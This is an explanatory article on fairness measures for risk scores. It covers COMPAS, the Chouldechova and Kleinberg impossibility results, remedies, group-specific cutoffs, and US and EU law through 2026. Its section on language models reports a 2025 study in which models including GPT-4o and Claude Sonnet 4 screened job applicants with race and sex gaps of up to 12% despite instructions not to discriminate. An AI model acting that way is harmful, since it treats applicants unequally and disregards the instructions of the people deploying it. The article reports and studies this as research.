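The cases on pensions, premiums and retirement ages were all about whether an organisation may use a group label. But a lender can delete race from its model and still approve 80% of one group and 20% of another. Researchers who study automated decisions therefore also compare results, such as what share of each group a system selects and how often it is wrong about them. Several of these comparisons are reasonable tests of fairness, but when groups really differ, a system generally can't pass all of them.

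### Two verdicts on one risk score

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a high-risk score, and among those who did, black defendants were about half as likely to have had a low-risk score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased. Northpointe, the company that made it, replied that black and white defendants with high-risk scores went on to reoffend at similar rates.

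Both were right about the numbers because they measured different things. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines the measures they used and two others. In the table, *R* is a person's group, *S* is the score, and *Y* is 1 for people who reoffend and 0 for people who don't. "High" means a score above some cutoff, and the vertical line means "given".

| Measure | What has to be equal across groups | In symbols |
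|---|---|---|
| Calibration | The share of people with any given score who reoffend | P(*Y* = 1 ∣ *S* = *s*, *R*) |
| Equal predictive value | The share of people rated high-risk who reoffend | P(*Y* = 1 ∣ high, *R*) |
| Equal error rates | The share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk (the false positive rate) and the share of reoffenders rated low-risk (the miss rate) | P(high ∣ *Y* = 0, *R*) and P(low ∣ *Y* = 1, *R*) |
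| Equal selection rates | The share of the whole group rated high-risk | P(high ∣ *R*) |

Predictive value and error rates are easy to confuse, just as "most chefs are men" is easy to confuse with "most men are chefs". Predictive value is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffended. Error rates are the shares of people the tool rated wrongly, calculated separately for those who reoffended and those who did not.

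Chouldechova checked all of these measures except equal selection rates, which make sense for jobs or university places but are hard to justify as a goal when predicting crime. In the records of 6,150 black and white defendants, the scores were roughly calibrated and predictive values were about equal at any cutoff of 4 or more, but the error rates were unequal across the range of cutoffs. Some critics had complained that ProPublica's cutoff of 4 was too low and suggested 7, but the error rates were still unequal at 7.

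### Why the tool could not pass both tests

Suppose that 50% of one group and 20% of another will reoffend, and that a tool has a predictive value of 70% and a miss rate of 30% in both groups. On these two measures, the tool appears to treat the groups equally. The table shows the results for 1,000 people from each group.

| | Group where 50% reoffend | Group where 20% reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
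| Reoffenders rated high-risk | 350 | 140 |
| Everyone rated high-risk | 500 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high-risk | 150 | 60 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

In the group where half reoffend, the tool rates 70% of the 500 reoffenders high-risk, or 350 people. Those 350 must make up 70% of everyone it rates high-risk, so it rates 500 people high-risk, including 150 who don't reoffend. The same calculation gives 60 such errors in the other group, spread over 800 people who don't reoffend, compared with 500 in the first group.

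Chouldechova puts this in one equation, where *p* is the group's base rate, PPV the predictive value, FNR the miss rate and FPR the false positive rate:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

With a predictive value of 0.7 and a miss rate of 0.3, the last two terms multiply to 0.3 in both groups. The first term is 1 when half the group reoffends and 1/4 when a fifth does, so the false positive rates have to be 30% and 7.5%. The tool could reduce the false positive rate to 7.5% in the group where half reoffend and keep its predictive value, but only by missing 82.5% of that group's reoffenders.

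*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result that does not need a cutoff. The first of its three conditions is a stricter form of calibration, in which scores are probabilities that must be correct within each group. The second is that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that non-reoffenders do too. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

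The core of the proof is short. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate. Call the average score of reoffenders *y* and that of non-reoffenders *x*. Then

*p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x* = *p*

For a group with a base rate of 50%, this simplifies to *x* = 1 − *y*, and for one with a base rate of 20%, to *x* = (1 − *y*)/4. If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, both equations can be true only when *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which means the tool gives every non-reoffender a risk of zero and every reoffender a risk of 100%.

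Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only when its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Neither proof depends on where the scores come from, so a judge who estimates risk from experience faces the same conflict as software.

### What the theorems leave open

Arithmetic explains only part of ProPublica's finding. The theorem implies that some imbalance in error rates had to exist, but not how large it would be. In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those figures, equal predictive values and equal miss rates, the equation gives a false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times as high as the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was nearly 2, partly because the tool also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white ones.

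Better prediction makes the conflict smaller. If the tool in the example had a predictive value of 90% and a miss rate of 10%, the two groups' false positive rates would be 10% and 2.5%, and the gap between them would fall from 22.5 percentage points to 7.5. For a weak tool, collecting better evidence may help more than choosing between fairness measures.

The proofs also take the recorded outcomes as given. Kleinberg and colleagues describe reoffending as future arrest, but police do not arrest everyone who commits a crime or watch every neighbourhood equally closely. If officers are quicker to arrest members of one group for the same behaviour, part of the difference in base rates comes from how they police.

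Neither paper says which measure to give up. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend one, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

### Error rates against calibration

The argument for equal error rates starts with the treatment of people who do not reoffend. Chouldechova considers a policy in which everyone rated high-risk gets the longest sentence in a range and everyone else gets the shortest. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between two groups' average sentences is then the width of the range multiplied by the difference in their false positive rates. If sentences run from zero to ten months, non-reoffenders in the example would serve an average of three months in one group and about three weeks in the other. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2020 that predictive value concerns what to believe about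 people, while error rates concern how to treat them, and that fairness is mainly about treatment.

Critics reply that a perfectly fair procedure can produce unequal error rates. The philosopher Brian Hedden made this point in 2021 with an example about coins, adapted here with invented numbers. Everyone holds a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads, and a predictor predicts heads whenever that chance is above half. In the first room, 500 people hold 60% coins and 500 hold 20% coins. In the second, 100 people hold 60% coins and 900 hold 20% coins. Among people whose coins land tails, the predictor wrongly predicts heads for 33% in the first room and only 5% in the second, although it treats identical coins the same way in both rooms. To equalize the rates by changing only its predictions in the first room, it would have to stop predicting heads for about 420 of the 500 people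 there with 60% coins, while still predicting heads for everyone with the same coin in the second room.

A group's false positive rate can also fall without anyone being better off. Suppose the police bring in 500 more people from the higher-rate group who would never reoffend, and the tool correctly rates them all low-risk. The group's false positive rate drops from 30% to 15%, but the same 150 people are still wrongly rated high-risk.

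Calibration has problems too, and the worst is that a careless or malicious decision-maker can satisfy it. In the city where a large employer in the south had closed, 74% of people of each race in the south would repay a loan. A lender who looks only at postcodes gives them all a score of 74% and, with a cutoff of 75%, refuses them all. The scores are calibrated for both races. But suppose half of those people have savings and would repay 94% of the time, and the other half would repay 54% of the time. The lender could have found the good borrowers by asking about savings, but a calibration check would not reveal that it failed to ask. A calibration check also compares scores with the same records that trained the model, so a score can predict arrests perfectly and still overstate one group's share of crime.

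Hedden's coin example seems to show decisively that unequal error rates don't prove unfairness. It is less useful for judging real systems, because defendants, unlike his coins, don't have labels stating their true risk. If an error gap is larger than the groups' base rates would produce, investigators have good reason to check whether the tool had worse evidence about one group or whether someone distorted the records.

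### Choosing a remedy that fits the fault

If a decision relies too heavily on the label, the natural remedy is better evidence about individuals. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) notes that groups whose outcomes are harder to predict get less extreme scores, and so tend to lose out when an organisation selects the highest scorers. The same problem arose with the employer's cutoff, where fewer able applicants from the badly measured group reached the required score. In 2021 Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that American credit scores were less precise for minority borrowers, and estimated that making them equally precise would cut the disparity in loan approvals by about half. They based this estimate on past records, and somebody would have to pay for the extra information.

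Taking away evidence about individuals can increase discrimination between groups. Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr sent about 15,000 invented job applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after laws banned questions about criminal records on application forms. At companies that had asked the question, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar black applicants before the ban and 43% more after it. Employers apparently used race to guess who had a record once they could no longer ask. But the ban also removed a barrier for people with records, and restoring the question would bring that barrier back.

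A group that nobody tries needs wider sampling. In *Hiring as Exploration*, the economists Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman built a program for screening CVs that gives extra credit to applicants whose prospects are uncertain, as bandit algorithms do. They tested it on the records of a large American firm. The program would have raised the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those chosen for interview from about 10% to more than 20%, whereas ordinary supervised learning would have cut it to roughly 5% or less. The people it chose were also more likely to be hired than the ones the firm's recruiters had picked. The researchers could observe results only for applicants the firm had actually interviewed, which makes this weaker evidence than a live trial. Exploration also means spending some interviews on people who currently look less promising. (In the hiring game, a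 bonus for variety worked better than any appeal to fairness, though it paid the models to rotate the groups.)

Sometimes a model accurately predicts the wrong thing. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost, as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers trained one version to predict costs and another to predict the number of active chronic illnesses. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group in the first version and 27% in the second. The patients chosen by illness accounted for about 12% of later costs, compared with about 17% for those chosen by cost. That drop would matter more to a hospital that wanted the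 program to save money than to one that wanted to treat the sickest patients. The number of chronic illnesses is also an imperfect measure of health, since it counts only those a doctor has diagnosed.

### Different cutoffs for different groups

An organisation that wants equal error rates can apply a different cutoff to each group. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro tested this in 2016 on about 300,000 American credit scores. They compared the profit a lender would make under several rules with the maximum possible profit.

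| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal approval rates among people who would repay | 92.8% |
| Equal error rates of both kinds | 80.2% |
| Equal approval rates overall | 69.8% |

In criminal justice, the harm falls on different people. Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues, in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), used the Broward County records to compare rules for deciding whom to detain before trial. They estimated that equalising false positive rates would lead to 7% more violent crime by released defendants than simply detaining those with the highest risk. About 14% of the people detained would have been released under the simpler rule. Equalising detention rates would lead to 9% more violent crime than the simpler rule. Some of the additional victims would presumably live in the same neighbourhoods as the defendants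 the rule was meant to help.

Someone has to choose where to set a single cutoff, so it is less neutral than these estimates make it look. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender does between 2.6 times and more than 15 times as much harm as wrongly rating someone high-risk. Minimising the total harm would mean setting the cutoff at a 28% risk of reoffending on the lower estimate and about 6% on the higher one. A lower cutoff wrongly rates more people high-risk, and more of them will come from whichever group has more people just above the cutoff.

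Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden American employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs by race or sex, even to equalise errors between groups.

### Instructions and training for language models

Telling a language model to be fair is easy, but it may not work in realistic settings. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks had models including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 decide which job applicants to interview. Instructions not to discriminate worked when the prompt was short and artificial. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company or a requirement to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups despite the instructions. The differences consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, as in other recent audits.

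Karvonen and Marks then found the patterns of activity inside the models that corresponded to race and sex, and neutralised them as the models ran. This cut the gaps to below 2.5% in every case, and usually below 1%, with little loss of performance on other tasks. But the method requires access to a model's internal workings, which most employers who rent a model from a developer do not have.

Reasoning before answering reduced stereotyped word pairings in some models, but it makes each answer slower and more expensive. The drawback of further training is harder to notice, because training can improve what a model says about a group without changing the model's decisions, as it did in the older models that penalised African American English.

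### When ignoring the group is the mistake

A model that has learned never to distinguish between groups will be wrong whenever the distinction matters. Doctors diagnose anaemia at a lower level of haemoglobin in women than in men, and a program that applied the male threshold to everyone would diagnose anaemia in many healthy women. The American military draft applies only to men. In 2025, Angelina Wang and three colleagues built a test around cases like these. It has about 16,000 questions in eight scenarios, some of which call for treating groups differently and some for treating them alike. Of the ten models they tested, even those that did very well on standard tests of bias could do badly at telling the two kinds of case apart. Methods for reducing bias sometimes made models worse at it.

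Risk scores have the same problem with sex. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a formula that leaves sex out overstates women's risk. In the Broward County data, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. Chouldechova mentions early findings that another tool, used by the federal courts, was calibrated by race but not by sex. A judge who gave a man and a woman the same sentence for the same score would treat the woman as more dangerous than she was.

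In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted this reasoning. Eric Loomis had objected that COMPAS, which a court used in sentencing him, took his sex into account, and the judges answered that doing so made the tool more accurate. The US Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument about life expectancy in the Los Angeles pension case. But Title VII does not cover sentencing, and Loomis based his appeal on due process instead of equal protection, so the two rulings do not strictly conflict.

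Including race in a medical prediction can correct for data that are less reliable for one group, even when race has no biological relevance. In 2024 Anna Zink, Ziad Obermeyer and Emma Pierson studied predictions of bowel cancer, which depend partly on family history. Black patients' family histories were less reliable, possibly because their relatives had been less likely to get a diagnosis. A formula that ignored race treated "no family history" as equally reassuring for everyone, so it underestimated Black patients' risk. Adding race to the formula corrected for the less reliable histories. If doctors recorded family histories equally well for all patients, this reason for using race would disappear.

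### The rules at the end of 2026

European law has more detailed rules, but the main ones do not apply yet. The AI Act classes systems as high-risk if they help make decisions in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. Their providers will have to examine training data for bias, keep records, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days beforehand. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

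The Act does not specify which measure of fairness a system has to meet. However, *Article 4a* of the amended Act lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This addresses a practical problem for the hypothetical lender, who needed a record of race to tell whether postcodes were standing in for it.

American law has long treated large departures from equal selection rates as a warning sign. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a hiring practice that disproportionately excludes one group can be unlawful even if the employer did not intend the exclusion, unless the practice is necessary for the job. Guidelines from 1978 treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. An employer that accepted 60% of men and 40% of women would fall below that threshold,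 since 40 is two thirds of 60.

The federal government has turned against the doctrine. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using it as far as possible. On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) that its reading of the disparate-impact provisions was unconstitutional. According to the Justice Department, employers need only show that a practice is reasonable, useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. People who sue would have to prove that the particular practice caused the unequal outcome and point to an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap. The government argues that liability for unequal results pushes employers into choosing people by race. Critics make the same objection to equal selection rates.

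Other agencies have moved in the same direction. The Transportation Department is rescinding part of its disparate-impact rule, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports a similar change for schools. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the hiring guidelines. These changes do not repeal the statute, and individuals can still bring disparate-impact claims, as they can under state law, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

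The most closely watched of these private cases is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley and other applicants say Workday's software, which many large employers use to screen applications, discriminated against them because of race, age or disability. The EEOC supported Mobley early in the case, citing guidance that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective claim, and more than 15,000 have done so.

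Workday says that its software uses only qualifications, not protected traits. Even if that is true, the software could still use proxies for those traits. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Lin let the applicants argue that the software detects signs of disability, such as gaps in employment history. She also allowed claims under California law, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the proper procedure.

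On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and to refuse permission for wider class actions, which it says could cover millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined, and that employers decide whom to reject. It says applicants reported the same rejections and lack of replies from 112 employers that had switched on the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over do not include ages. Without them, nobody can calculate a selection rate for people over 40, let alone an error rate. Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.
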